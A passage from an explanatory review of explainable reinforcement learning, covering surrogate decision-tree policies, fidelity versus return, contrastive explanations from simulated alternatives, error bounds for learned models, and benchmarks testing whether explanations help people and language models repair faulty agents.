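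When the agent can recover easily, u is small and the possible loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². On the grid, u is 1, because a wrong move wastes at most one step. When one mistake can ruin the whole episode, u can be as large as T, and the possible loss may still grow in proportion to T².

Measuring agreement on the surrogate's own path would also reveal the 50-leaf tree's errors. Over 1,000 steps, the tree disagrees with the agent 877 times, 803 of them at the wall. This measurement is a good test of whether the surrogate can act like the agent, but it is less useful for estimating how well the surrogate describes the agent's normal behavior, because it includes many states the agent would never reach.

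### From SILVER to ReShap

SILVER, which worked on CartPole and MountainCar, shows what can go wrong when a surrogate learns from a few carefully selected states. It calculates Shapley values for the agent's action in each recorded state and groups states with similar values into clusters, one per action. It then fits a linear formula to states on the border between clusters.

*ReShap* identifies several limits of this approach. SILVER needs well-defined features, which a screen full of pixels doesn't provide. It produces only linear formulas and works with only two actions. With more actions, a border state can be close to several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action the agent would take.

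Qian and Zhao had already tried to solve the labeling problem by running the agent's policy on each border state and recording its action. But they used only one border state for each pair of actions, which gave them 36 training examples for MsPacman (nine actions) and 153 for RoadRunner (18 actions). One of their surrogates for MsPacman agreed with the agent in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. A tree for RoadRunner agreed in only 54.7% but scored higher than the agent.

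*ReShap*, which shares two authors with that work, drops the border states. Its method works as follows:

1. The trained agent plays 1,000 episodes, and the researchers record every state and action.
2. They describe each state by the 16 image features in Atari games and by eight physical features in LunarLander.
3. They calculate Shapley values, but these play no part in selecting the training examples.
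4. They fit three surrogates to all the recorded pairs: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which calculates a score for each action and picks the highest.
5. They compare each surrogate's actions and return with the agent's.

The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's. DQN and A2C are standard training methods, like PPO. The A2C agents for the two Atari games took only one action, so the table leaves them out.

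| Problem | Training method | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman | DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

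Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the evidence is evenly split between left and right, the regression outputs 2, which is the main engine.

The trees did worst on LunarLander, the problem with the fewest features and actions. This may be because a small error can make the lander crash, or because Atari games can be repetitive. In Sieusahai and Guzdial's tests, agreement usually fell when play was more varied. The trees' success in the two Atari games is therefore only modest evidence that they would match the agent in unfamiliar states.

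### Why a return of 198% is a warning

For the LunarLander agent trained with DQN, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the agent's return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. *ReShap* concludes from results like these that higher fidelity doesn't always come with higher return, and it treats return as the main measure. Return is a sensible main measure for a surrogate that will replace the agent, but not for one that will explain it.

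A surrogate that always chose the agent's action would earn the agent's return on average, so returns of 45.6% and 198.4% of the agent's are both signs of different behavior. The tree's return is 54.4 percentage points below the agent's, and the logistic regression's is 98.4 points above it. These gaps fit the fidelity scores, because the surrogate with lower agreement also has the return that differs more. The logistic regression is also the kind of surrogate Bewley warned about, one that outperforms the agent and can hide the agent's faults.

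A return close to the agent's, such as 102.7% of it, may differ only by chance. Percentages can also exaggerate a difference when the agent's return is low, and DQN and A2C produced the weaker agents on LunarLander. A return of exactly 100% wouldn't prove agreement, as the two-leaf policy on the grid shows.

Two surrogates can also perform equally well but explain an agent differently. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, SILVER and *ReShap* had comparable results with PPO. SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and its rate of rotation equal weight, while *ReShap*'s gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the rate. If both formulas describe the same agent, we can't tell from their performance which one is right about what drives its actions.

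Agreement can also be mistaken for the agent's confidence. The researchers used a language model to describe their surrogates in words. In one leaf of a MsPacman tree, the agent had chosen action 7 in 75,899 of 76,141 recorded states (99.7%). The generated explanation included the claim that the agent itself considered this a high-certainty situation. The count doesn't support that claim, because an agent that always takes its highest-rated action would produce the same count even if it rated action 7 only slightly above the others.

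### What the people in the study were asked

*ReShap* also includes a study in which 50 participants received four MsPacman states and a decision tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers measured their accuracy and response time, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. In a separate task, participants watched pairs of clips of the original agent and a surrogate, and rated their trust in each one's decisions.

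An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action. This measures whether people can follow the tree, and they could get every answer right even if the tree misrepresented the agent.

The questions also don't seem to fit the new tree. The new tree begins by testing feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The worked example of Qian and Zhao's earlier tree uses those three features, with values on the same scale. The earlier tree gives action 7 for question 2, for instance. If the questions belong to the earlier tree, the answers provide little evidence about whether people can follow the new one.

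The researchers acknowledge that their study with people covered only one game and one type of surrogate, and that all their environments were virtual. They hope models trained on both images and text will eventually replace the unnamed Atari features with ones that people can understand.

### Training a surrogate to agree

If return is the wrong goal for an explanation, researchers could train the surrogate for agreement directly. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a method called FIPE. They argue that VIPER's weighting favors return over agreement. FIPE evaluates a surrogate with a score that includes a penalty for disagreement:

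score = return − η × (agent's probability of the action − surrogate's probability of the action)²

The number η (eta) sets the weight given to disagreement. During training, the agent and the surrogate share control, and the agent's share shrinks over time. After each round, the method tests the candidate surrogates in a small number of games and drops the worst if there are more than ten.

The table shows FIPE's results on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II with either three or eight marines on each side. Agreement is the share of states where the surrogate chose the same action as the agent.

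| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Wins, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGER tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE nearest neighbors | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

A nearest-neighbor surrogate uses the agent's actions in the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine draws boundaries between the actions.

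In the smaller battle, FIPE raised the tree's agreement by more than 17 percentage points over both older methods. In the larger one, its tree gained less than three points. Agreement in the larger battle ranges only from 76.5% to 79.1%, while the share of wins ranges from 0.7% to 78.8%. The tree with the highest agreement won fewer than a quarter of its battles. An average agreement of about 77% is a very poor predictor of how a surrogate will play, because it doesn't show which mistakes the surrogate makes or where they lead.

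None of the surrogates for the larger battle is very faithful, since even the best disagrees with the agent in about one state in five. The two that won most often are also harder to read than a short tree. Liu and colleagues argue that with unlimited data the surrogate should converge to the agent, but it can do so only if it can represent the agent's policy. For example, a 50-leaf tree that tests x and y separately would not become exact on the 100-by-100 grid with any amount of training.

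### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Action agreement is only one way to measure faithfulness, and other measures can disagree even when nobody has to estimate anything from a sample. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that identify the features behind a single prediction. They proved that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Two of the three are easy to compare:

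- Sufficiency keeps only the features named in the explanation and checks how far the model's score falls. A smaller fall means a more faithful explanation.
- Comprehensiveness removes the named features and keeps the rest. A larger fall means a more faithful explanation.

Suppose a car's agent brakes with these probabilities, depending on which of three warning signals it receives:

| Signals received | Probability of braking |
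|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% |
| Only A | 60% |
| Only B | 20% |
| B and C | 90% |
| A and C | 60% |

One explanation attributes the braking to signal A, and another attributes it to signal B. Keeping only A lowers the probability of braking by 40 points, while keeping only B lowers it by 80, so the explanation that names A scores better on sufficiency. Removing A lowers the probability by 10 points, while removing B lowers it by 40, so the explanation that names B scores better on comprehensiveness.

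Both calculations are correct, but they test different claims. Signal A comes closer than B to being enough to make the car brake, while removing B reduces the chance of braking more than removing A does. The third measure, infidelity, checks how accurately the credits given to the features predict changes in the model's score.

Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures of faithfulness and found that they differ in which changed inputs they compare, what result counts in the explanation's favor, and how they combine the results. They argue that a faithful explanation must always be accurate about the model, but that this leaves open what the explanation claims. Knowing how the explanation will be used can help determine that. In the United States, for example, a lender that denies credit must state the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually considered.

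Their analysis covers prediction models, not agents or surrogate policies, but a similar choice arises with surrogates. On the 100-by-100 grid, the rule that goes Up only when x equals y always matches the agent on its route, while the 50-leaf tree matches it far more often over all states. The rule is the more faithful surrogate for someone who wants to know what the agent does on its usual trip. If the agent will start from random cells, the tree's individual choices are much more reliable, although following them from one cell to the next would almost never lead to the goal.

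## Whether "why this rather than that?" can be answered when the alternative must be simulated

Researchers can test a surrogate against a record of what the agent did. A contrastive explanation also includes a claim about something the agent didn't do, and no record of that exists. Unless the problem is small enough to write out both futures, researchers have to simulate the alternative, and any mistake in the simulation carries over into the explanation.

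### Turning a question into a policy

Van der Waa and colleagues answer a contrastive question in four steps:

1. Classifiers label each state with concepts such as "next to a forest," like Hayes and Shah's predicates. Another set predicts the outcomes of actions, such as "in a trap," and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad.
2. The method turns the foil into a policy by adding a bonus to the actions named in the question:

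 Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's learned values, Q_I holds the bonuses, and the foil policy chooses its actions from Q_f. A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, simulates both policies for n steps. Where several next states are possible, the method can follow the most probable one. It then translates both simulated paths into concepts and outcomes, and reports those that appear on only one path.

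In cell (3, 1) of the 4-by-4 grid, Q_t is −2 for Up and −3 for Right, so any bonus above 1 makes the foil policy go Right. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the current state, and the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behavior.

The published formula for the bonus doesn't always work as intended. It multiplies the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards, and in (3, 1) both moves give a reward of −1. The bonus is then zero, so the "foil" policy still goes Up. The bonus has to exceed the difference in long-term value to work.

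### A question about the forest and the monster

In van der Waa and colleagues' grid, the agent travels from the bottom left to the top right. Forest tiles carry a small penalty. Stepping into a trap or next to the monster carries a large penalty and ends the episode. The monster approaches once the agent enters its part of the grid. The user asks why the agent goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up.

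For this question, Q_I rewards Right until the "wall on the right" classifier gives a yes, and then rewards Up. The paper doesn't print a finished answer, so the simulated results below are invented to show the last step:

| Concept or outcome | Agent's policy | Foil policy |
|---|---|---|
| Next to a wall | Yes | Yes |
| Next to the forest | Yes | No |
| Next to a trap | No | Yes |
| Next to the monster | No | Yes |
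| At the goal | Yes | No |

The wall is left out because it appears on both paths. The answer would be "Going up first takes me past the forest to the goal. Going right first would take me past a trap and then to the monster."

Following only the most probable path can hide a serious risk. Suppose the foil takes the agent along ten cells beside a row of traps, with a 10% chance of slipping into a trap at each step. The most probable path has no slips, so the explanation would not mention falling into a trap, even though this would happen 65% of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a Markov chain, which keeps all the possible paths and their probabilities, could replace the single path. This would fix the omission but require more computation.

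### What a small grid provides for free

The designer of a grid wrote its rules and therefore knows its transition model. For other problems, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a model to predict transitions. They left larger problems to future work and noted that simulating several policies in a large state space could take a lot of computation.

The concepts are also easy to define on a grid. Five were enough for the monster question, but a missing concept can leave an answer empty. In (3, 1), Up and Right both keep the agent beside the wall and eventually take it to the goal. Unless the concepts include time, the two lists are identical, and the method can't show that Right wastes a move.

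The list of sensible foils is also short on a small grid. The 4-by-4 grid has 20 shortest routes from corner to opposite corner, so a user who asks about the agent's route has 19 others to choose from. The 100-by-100 grid has more than 10⁵⁸. This growth is a problem for a method that has to guess which foil the user has in mind, but not when the user names one.

### How a small model error grows

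A standard calculation bounds the error in a simulated return. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error in total variation, which is the biggest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event. If ε is 0.001, no predicted probability for the next step is off by more than 0.1 percentage points. If each reward lies between 0 and R and the discount factor γ is below 1, the expected return from any state is at most R/(1 − γ).

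Let Δ be the largest error, over all states, in the simulated return of a policy. If the model gives the rewards correctly, the error has two sources:

- The model gives the wrong probabilities for the next state. This changes the expected return from there by at most ε × R/(1 − γ).
- The simulated return from each next state may itself be wrong, by at most Δ.

Both affect the return one step later, so γ multiplies them:

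Δ ≤ γ × [εR/(1 − γ) + Δ]

Moving the Δ terms to one side gives

Δ ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

A contrast subtracts one simulated return from another, so its error can be twice as large. For ε = 0.001 and R = 1, the limits are:

| γ | Highest possible return | Error limit, one policy | Error limit, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 1,998 |

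The same one-step error is almost harmless at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 the limit is almost the entire range of possible returns. The square appears because a longer horizon allows more errors and gives each one more time to affect the return. Mistakes compound in much the same way when a surrogate imitates an agent.

Some problems come close to this worst case. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly includes a 0.1% chance per step of falling into a pit with no rewards. At γ = 0.99, the true return is 100 and the simulated one is about 91. The error is about 9, close to the limit of 9.9.

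Many errors do much less damage. A model that mispredicts only the 40 lamps on the grid still gives the right return, because the lamps don't affect the return. The simulated returns of two policies may also share an error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But if we know only that ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.99, we can't be sure which policy is better unless the two simulated returns differ by more than 19.8.

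Van der Waa and colleagues' explanations describe events more than returns, and the error in an event's simulated probability has a similar limit. After n steps, the probability of an event such as meeting the monster can be wrong by at most n × ε, which is 10 percentage points for 100 steps and ε = 0.001.

### Foils lead where data is scarce

The limit is valid only if ε covers every state that the simulated policies can reach. A model trained on the agent's play may be accurate on the agent's usual route but very inaccurate elsewhere. From the bottom-left corner of the 4-by-4 grid, the agent never goes Right first, so even a million recorded trips would not show what happens when it does. That result is easy to guess on a grid, but it is much harder to predict how a robot will fall from recordings of it walking.

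Even when the model has some data on the alternative, it may not have enough. By the 3/n formula, a 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% event takes about 3,000 trials of the same action in the same situation. Training records help because agents try bad actions during training, but they may contain few examples of a long series of unusual actions. People often ask about an alternative because it differs from what the agent normally does, and the model has the least data on those cases.

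### Recording expected futures during training

Another approach is to store the agent's expectations while it learns. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that these expectations can't always be recovered from the learned values afterward. In their example, an agent can go up or down from its starting point, and the best return is 2 either way, so the value doesn't show which future the agent learned to expect. The grid agent's values have the same ambiguity in (1, 1), where both actions have a value of −4.

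Yau and colleagues conclude that no after-the-fact method can recover the agent's intended outcomes. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because someone with the policy and an accurate simulator can still run the agent and see where it goes. However, the simulation shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

Their method therefore keeps a second table, H, alongside the table of values. For each state and action, H holds the expected number of future visits to every pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Each update to a value comes with a matching update to H:

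H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, 1₍s,a₎ counts the current visit, s′ is the next state, and a* is the highest-valued action in s′. If both tables start at zero and each state-action pair has a fixed reward, multiplying the visits in H by their rewards and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a) throughout training.

In the fully trained table, the entry for Up in (3, 1) would contain one visit to Up in (3, 1) and one to Up in (3, 2), for a return of −2. The entry for Right in (3, 1) would contain those two visits and the wasted move, for a return of −3. The contrastive explanation is the difference between the two entries.

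The blackjack experiment shows why an agent's expectations can matter more than an accurate simulation. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience stopped taking cards too early. Its table showed that it expected to go bust more often than it really would, which explained why it stopped. An accurate simulation of taking another card would have shown the lower risk, but not the agent's reason for stopping.

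The method becomes harder to use as problems grow, because a full H table has (states × actions)² entries, which is 1,024 for the 4-by-4 grid and 400 million for the 100-by-100 grid. Yau and colleagues tested it on blackjack, a taxi problem with 500 states, and cart-pole, whose continuous states they divided into 162 bins. They also trained neural networks to approximate H, but then H is no longer guaranteed to match the values exactly. They acknowledge that the method best suits problems where tables already work well, and suggest storing visits to human-recognizable concepts instead of individual states.

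### Making the predictions part of the decision

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built an agent that uses its predictions to choose actions. One neural network predicts the future totals of features that people have named, such as fuel use or damage to a base. Another network, C, combines these predictions, F(s, a), into a value:

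Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a))

To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the method divides the difference in their values into contributions from the predicted features. It then looks for the smallest set of favorable contributions that outweighs all the unfavorable ones. If the contributions are +5, +2, +1 and −4, the +5 is enough by itself.

Lin and colleagues tested the agent on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. Tug of War has an enormous state space and thousands of actions. With 17 features, the Tug of War agent won nearly 100% of its games against its training opponent. A version with 131 features was less stable, but both versions performed at least as well as standard agents.

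In one Tug of War position, the agent bought units for the top lane instead of the bottom one. The main reason was that it predicted Immortals, a type of enemy unit, would do about 80% damage to its top base if it chose the bottom lane and almost none if it chose the top.

This method doesn't need a simulator when the question is asked. Its explanations use the same predictions that determine the action, so they can be faithful to the agent even when those predictions are wrong. Against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent bought too little defense for its bottom lane and lost. The explanation correctly showed that the agent had put too much weight on the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane. Lin and colleagues think it made this mistake because it had never lost to such an attack in training.

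They also compared the predictions with simulations for every action in states from the agent's own play, and the errors were small by the end of training. This tests one unusual action followed by the agent's normal behavior, but not a foil that continues for many steps, such as going right all the way to the wall. The method also can't explain an existing network, because the agent must be trained this way from the beginning.

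### Causal diagrams for StarCraft II

A simulation can be simpler if it includes only the causes that matter to the question. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) had a person draw a diagram of which variables affect which others, and under which actions. During training, their method learns equations that estimate the size of each effect. To answer a "why not?" question, it traces the effects of the chosen action and the alternative through the diagram and reports the differences.

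The main example is a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. A user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, while the diagram's equations give three as the best number of depots for building barracks. The explanation is that more depots will eventually let the agent destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The diagram makes the simulation manageable, but it also determines which reasons an explanation can contain. Nine variables form 36 pairs, and a person can consider whether each has a causal link, but 100 variables form 4,950 pairs.

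Madumal and colleagues also tested their method on five standard control problems, using the equations to predict the agent's next action. They argue that approximate equations can still be useful for explanation. But predicting the agent's action doesn't show that the equations are right about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Testing that would require trying the other action and comparing the result with the equations' prediction.

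### Separate predictors for separate rewards

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues trained an extra network for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. Each network, called an influence predictor, learns how strongly its source affects each state and action. When a user proposes a different action, the method simulates both routes and compares the influences along them. The resulting explanation might be that going down would take the agent closer to dangerous blue obstacles.

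They also tested faithfulness automatically. On a small grid in MiniGrid, they added the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones, and picked the action with the highest total. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time, compared with 76% for a classifier that learned to combine the influences. Where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, the simple total matched 83% of the time, and agreement rose above 90% at higher thresholds.

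Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that these decisions matter most. They used a discount factor of 0.5 for the predictors, so an ideal influence halves with each extra step. For an object with a reward of −1, a threshold of 0.1 would include states within about four moves. The higher agreement is useful for explaining how the agent avoids a nearby danger, but less useful for explaining its plans far from any reward.

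They then used 15 influence predictors in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Over nine runs on the same map with different starting points, the combined influences differed from the agent's values by an average of 3.13% (root mean squared percentage error).

This doesn't mean the explanations were more faithful in Crafter than in MiniGrid, because one test compares values and the other compares actions. If two actions have values of 10.0 and 10.1, an error of 3% can reverse their order. Errors in individual predictors can also cancel in the total, although an explanation may mention only one or two of the predictors. The runs followed the agent's own behavior, so they didn't test the alternatives users ask about. The method still needs a simulator or a learned model to evaluate those alternatives.

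### Alternatives with only a few changes

When the goal is to propose a better policy, researchers can choose an alternative that is easy to compare with the current one. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, look for the highest-return policy that makes no more than a set number of changes per episode on average. Their explanation lists where the policies differ and whether each outcome the user cares about will be better, worse or unknown.

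The method answers "unknown" when the current policy's estimated outcome falls within the range of plausible estimates for the new one, which is useful when data is limited. However, Yao and colleagues assume that their estimates have little systematic error. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the range can be narrow and still exclude the true outcome.

The method was tested on a problem with 11 states and on a two-dimensional navigation task. In the navigation task, the best policy required three changes. It earned more reward than a policy limited to two changes but spent less time in the region where the user wanted to stay, so some users might prefer the more limited policy.

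To find differences in large problems, the method splits the simulation whenever the two policies choose actions that lead to different states. The computation grows exponentially with the number of splits. Limiting the number of changes keeps the explanation short, but even one change can take the agent to a state for which the model has no data.

### Counterfactual methods beyond grids

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as limited so far to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. These methods usually search for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently, and don't determine what a different action would have caused.

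In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) tested a method called RACCER on grids, highway driving, a farm and a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations. RACCER favours alternative states that the agent could reach in a few actions and with high certainty. In the bike-sharing system it produced more realistic explanations than earlier methods, but Gajcin found that it struggled with large action spaces. One version searches by trying every action in a state. With four actions, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five steps, and with 100 actions there are 10 billion. A good search avoids trying most of these sequences, but it has far more to rule out when there are more actions.

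### The same episode with a different action

Some users want to know what would have happened in one particular episode. Suppose a boat misses its dock on a day with a strong current. Simulating another trip with different steering doesn't show what that steering would have done that day if the simulated current is weaker. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two futures simulated by a learned model of an environment can both be plausible and still fail as a comparison if hidden conditions differ between them.

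*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) contains a proof that models trained only on what actually happened cannot answer such questions by themselves, however much data they have. It also proposes a correction:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + (prediction for the alternative − prediction for the actual action)

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will move 10 meters at full power and 6 at half power. At full power it actually moves 8 meters, because of the current. The estimate for half power on the same day is 8 + 6 − 10, or 4 meters.

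On four simulators that supplied images, this correction raised the share of variation the model explained (R²) from 38–46% to 86–96%. On a fifth, an underwater vehicle, it reached 90–94% but needed 16 times as much data. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) also found that altering an observed episode can be easier than predicting a new one when the environment is less predictable than the effects of the agent's actions. They used this finding to train agents rather than to explain their behaviour.

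The correction depends on actions and disturbances acting as separate forces, and its error grows with the square of the step length. It can fail when the outcome changes abruptly, for example if the boat would have hit the dock. With a long foil, the alternative route may also take the boat into water where nobody observed the current.

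## Whether a faithful explanation helps the person who reads it

An explanation can be true of an agent and still not help the person who reads it, so some researchers think usefulness, not fidelity, must carry over from small problems to large ones. An explanation is useful if people do better with it than without it at a task such as predicting the agent's next action, spotting a faulty agent or repairing one.

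An explanation can sound right without being faithful, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. It can also leave readers feeling that they understand the model when they are no better at predicting or fixing it.

### True or false, helpful or not

Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a data center. After training, its temperature sensor starts to read 5°C too high, so the agent wastes energy by cooling the room too much. The table shows four invented explanations that an engineer might receive:

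| Explanation | Faithful? | Useful? | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns up the cooling because the sensor reads 27°C, but the room is at 22°C | Yes | Yes | Checks the sensor and corrects it |
| The agent uses the most extra power in the afternoon | Yes | No | Investigates the afternoon workload, which is normal |
| The agent ignores the temperature sensor | No | Yes | Inspects the sensor and finds the error |
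| The agent gives no weight to the cost of energy | No | No | Raises the penalty for using energy and leaves the sensor as it is |

The explanation about the afternoon is true but misleading, because it describes a symptom unrelated to the cause. The claim that the agent ignores its sensor is false, since the sensor's reading makes the agent overcool the room. This false claim helps only because it happens to lead the engineer to the right place.

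### Repair as a test of understanding

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, argue that "to understand a mechanism is to be able to fix it when it breaks." Researchers usually test explanations in other ways, by asking people whether they feel they understand, measuring how closely a simpler model matches the agent, or having people predict what the agent will do. Rachum and colleagues care most about developers, who need to know why their agents fail. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), which studies agents built on language models, also treats an insight's ability to improve performance as part of explaining a model.

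Repair has a practical advantage in large problems, because anyone with a simulator can run the agent before and after a repair.

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark called EvalXRL, which would work as follows:

1. Researchers put a known fault into an agent's training code or its environment.
2. A language model acts as the repairer. It receives the source code, the agent's parameters and one explanation method, and it has no internet access.
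3. The repairer can use the method repeatedly, form a theory about the fault, test it and retrain the agent.
4. A separate program, which the repairer can't change, runs the repaired agent and scores it.

The score depends on the agent's performance P in three conditions:

repair score = (P after repair − P with the fault) / (P without the fault − P with the fault)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. Suppose the agent earns 20 without the fault, 8 with it and 17 after the repair. The repair recovers 9 of the 12 lost to the fault, so the score is 9/12, or 0.75.

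Two controls help to interpret the score. In the first, the repairer gets no explanation method. If it still brings the agent's return up to 14, for a score of 0.5, the method gets credit only for the 0.25 it adds. In the second, the repairer gets a plain description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect that even then the repair won't always be perfect, because fixing a fault can be harder than finding it.

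They plan to use three environments:

| Environment | The agent's task | Some of the planned faults |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure Grid, 6 by 6 cells | Collect treasures worth 10 or 1 and avoid pits that cost 5 | A discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99; a limit on rewards that removes the difference between large and small treasures |
| Data-center cooling | Balance energy cost, temperature and wear on equipment | A sensor that reads 5°C too high; training on summer weather and use in winter |
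| Traffic lights | Control the signals at several intersections | Training on quiet traffic and use at rush hour; rapid switching that raises throughput per second but lengthens the queues |

The faults are meant to be hard to find without thinking about how the agent behaves. For example, with a discount factor of 0.3, a large treasure two steps farther away than a small one is worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 by comparison, so the agent chooses the small one.

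The first round would cover three or four explanation methods. One is reward decomposition, which shows how much each source of reward contributes to the agent's expected return. Another compares the agent's actions or rewards with alternatives, as van der Waa and colleagues do. Decision trees from VIPER and programs like those of Verma and colleagues are a lower priority.

Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make the repair worse for at least one fault, probably by reporting a true symptom that isn't the cause. To detect this, they would also report scores without the lower limit. If a bad repair left the agent in the earlier example earning 5, its score would be 0 with the limit, the same as for no repair, and −0.25 without it. They also cite ALMANACS, a test on language models in which no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

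Rachum and colleagues published EvalXRL only as a design, and no results seem to have appeared since. Natan, Stern and Kalech offer a benchmark for a closely related problem, finding the root cause when an unexpected fault makes a trained agent fail. Their benchmark tests diagnosis algorithms, while EvalXRL would test how much an explanation contributes to a repair.

### Comparing the small environment with the large ones

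EvalXRL could provide some evidence about transfer that tests on a single grid can't. All three environments include a fault in which the agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend, so researchers could give the repairer explanations from the same method for this type of fault on the grid, in the data center and at the traffic lights. If the best methods on the grid were also the best in the other two environments, testing methods on grids would be a reasonable way to choose one for a larger problem.

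The raw gains would be hard to compare, because a language model may find a fault on a small grid just by reading the code. The scores in this table are invented to show the problem:

| | Treasure Grid | Data-center cooling |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| With the explanation method | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Full answer | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gain from the method | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Share of the possible gain | 50% | 40% |

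The method adds four times as much to the score in the data center as it does on the smaller problem, but that gain is a smaller share of what the full answer would have added. Without both controls, the method would seem to become more useful on the larger problem.

The environments also differ in more than size. For example, the cooling agent has continuous readings and actions, so a method could fail there even if the problem were small. A cleaner test would put the same fault into treasure grids with 6, 20 and 100 cells on each side, and measure both fidelity and repair at each size. Explanations that stayed faithful but no longer improved repair may have become too long to use. If explanations still improved repair as much after becoming less faithful, the repairer evidently didn't need an exact explanation for those faults.

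A language model's repair scores might also stay high when an explanation is too long for a person to follow, because the model could search all 4,879 leaves of VIPER's HalfCheetah tree. Rachum and colleagues think a method that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person, but they don't assume that a method that helps a language model will also help a person. They suggest checking the benchmark against about 12 people with software experience. The language model may also recognize common faults from its training data, which is another reason to compare every score with the score it gets without an explanation.

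People can also take a repair test directly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants correct a real robot arm that should keep a mug upright, close to the table and away from a laptop and people. The experiment compares corrections from participants who only watch the robot with those from participants who also learn which feature it needs help with.

### Finding an agent that can't see its own ship

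Some of the best evidence that explanations can help people comes from a study using the Atari game Space Invaders. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained two agents to play the game and hid the player's ship from one of them. The two agents had almost the same average score.

Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Each explanation paired a frame from the game with a similar frame in which the agent would choose a different action. For half the participants, a neural network generated the second frame. The others saw the most similar real frame from a record of 25 million, judged by the agent's internal representation.

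| | Generated frames | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent before the explanations | 17 of 30 (57%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Chose the faulty agent afterward | 27 of 30 (90%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Identified the specific fault afterward | 60% | 17% |

Nobody had identified the specific fault from the videos. The drop from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the real frames clearly didn't help people choose the faulty agent. Both groups answered twice and saw a summary of their own answers before the second attempt, so neither the repetition nor the summary explains why only one group improved.

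The real frames accurately showed the agent taking a different action, but they often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. In one pair for the faulty agent, the ship was in a different place, which wrongly suggested that the ship's position mattered to an agent that couldn't see it.

This problem is likely to get worse as the state space grows. On the 4-by-4 grid, the agent goes Up in (1, 1) and Right in (0, 1), so a real example of the other action is only one cell away. In Space Invaders, even 25 million frames didn't always include a close match. Olson and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect enough frames to guarantee a close match in a complex game.

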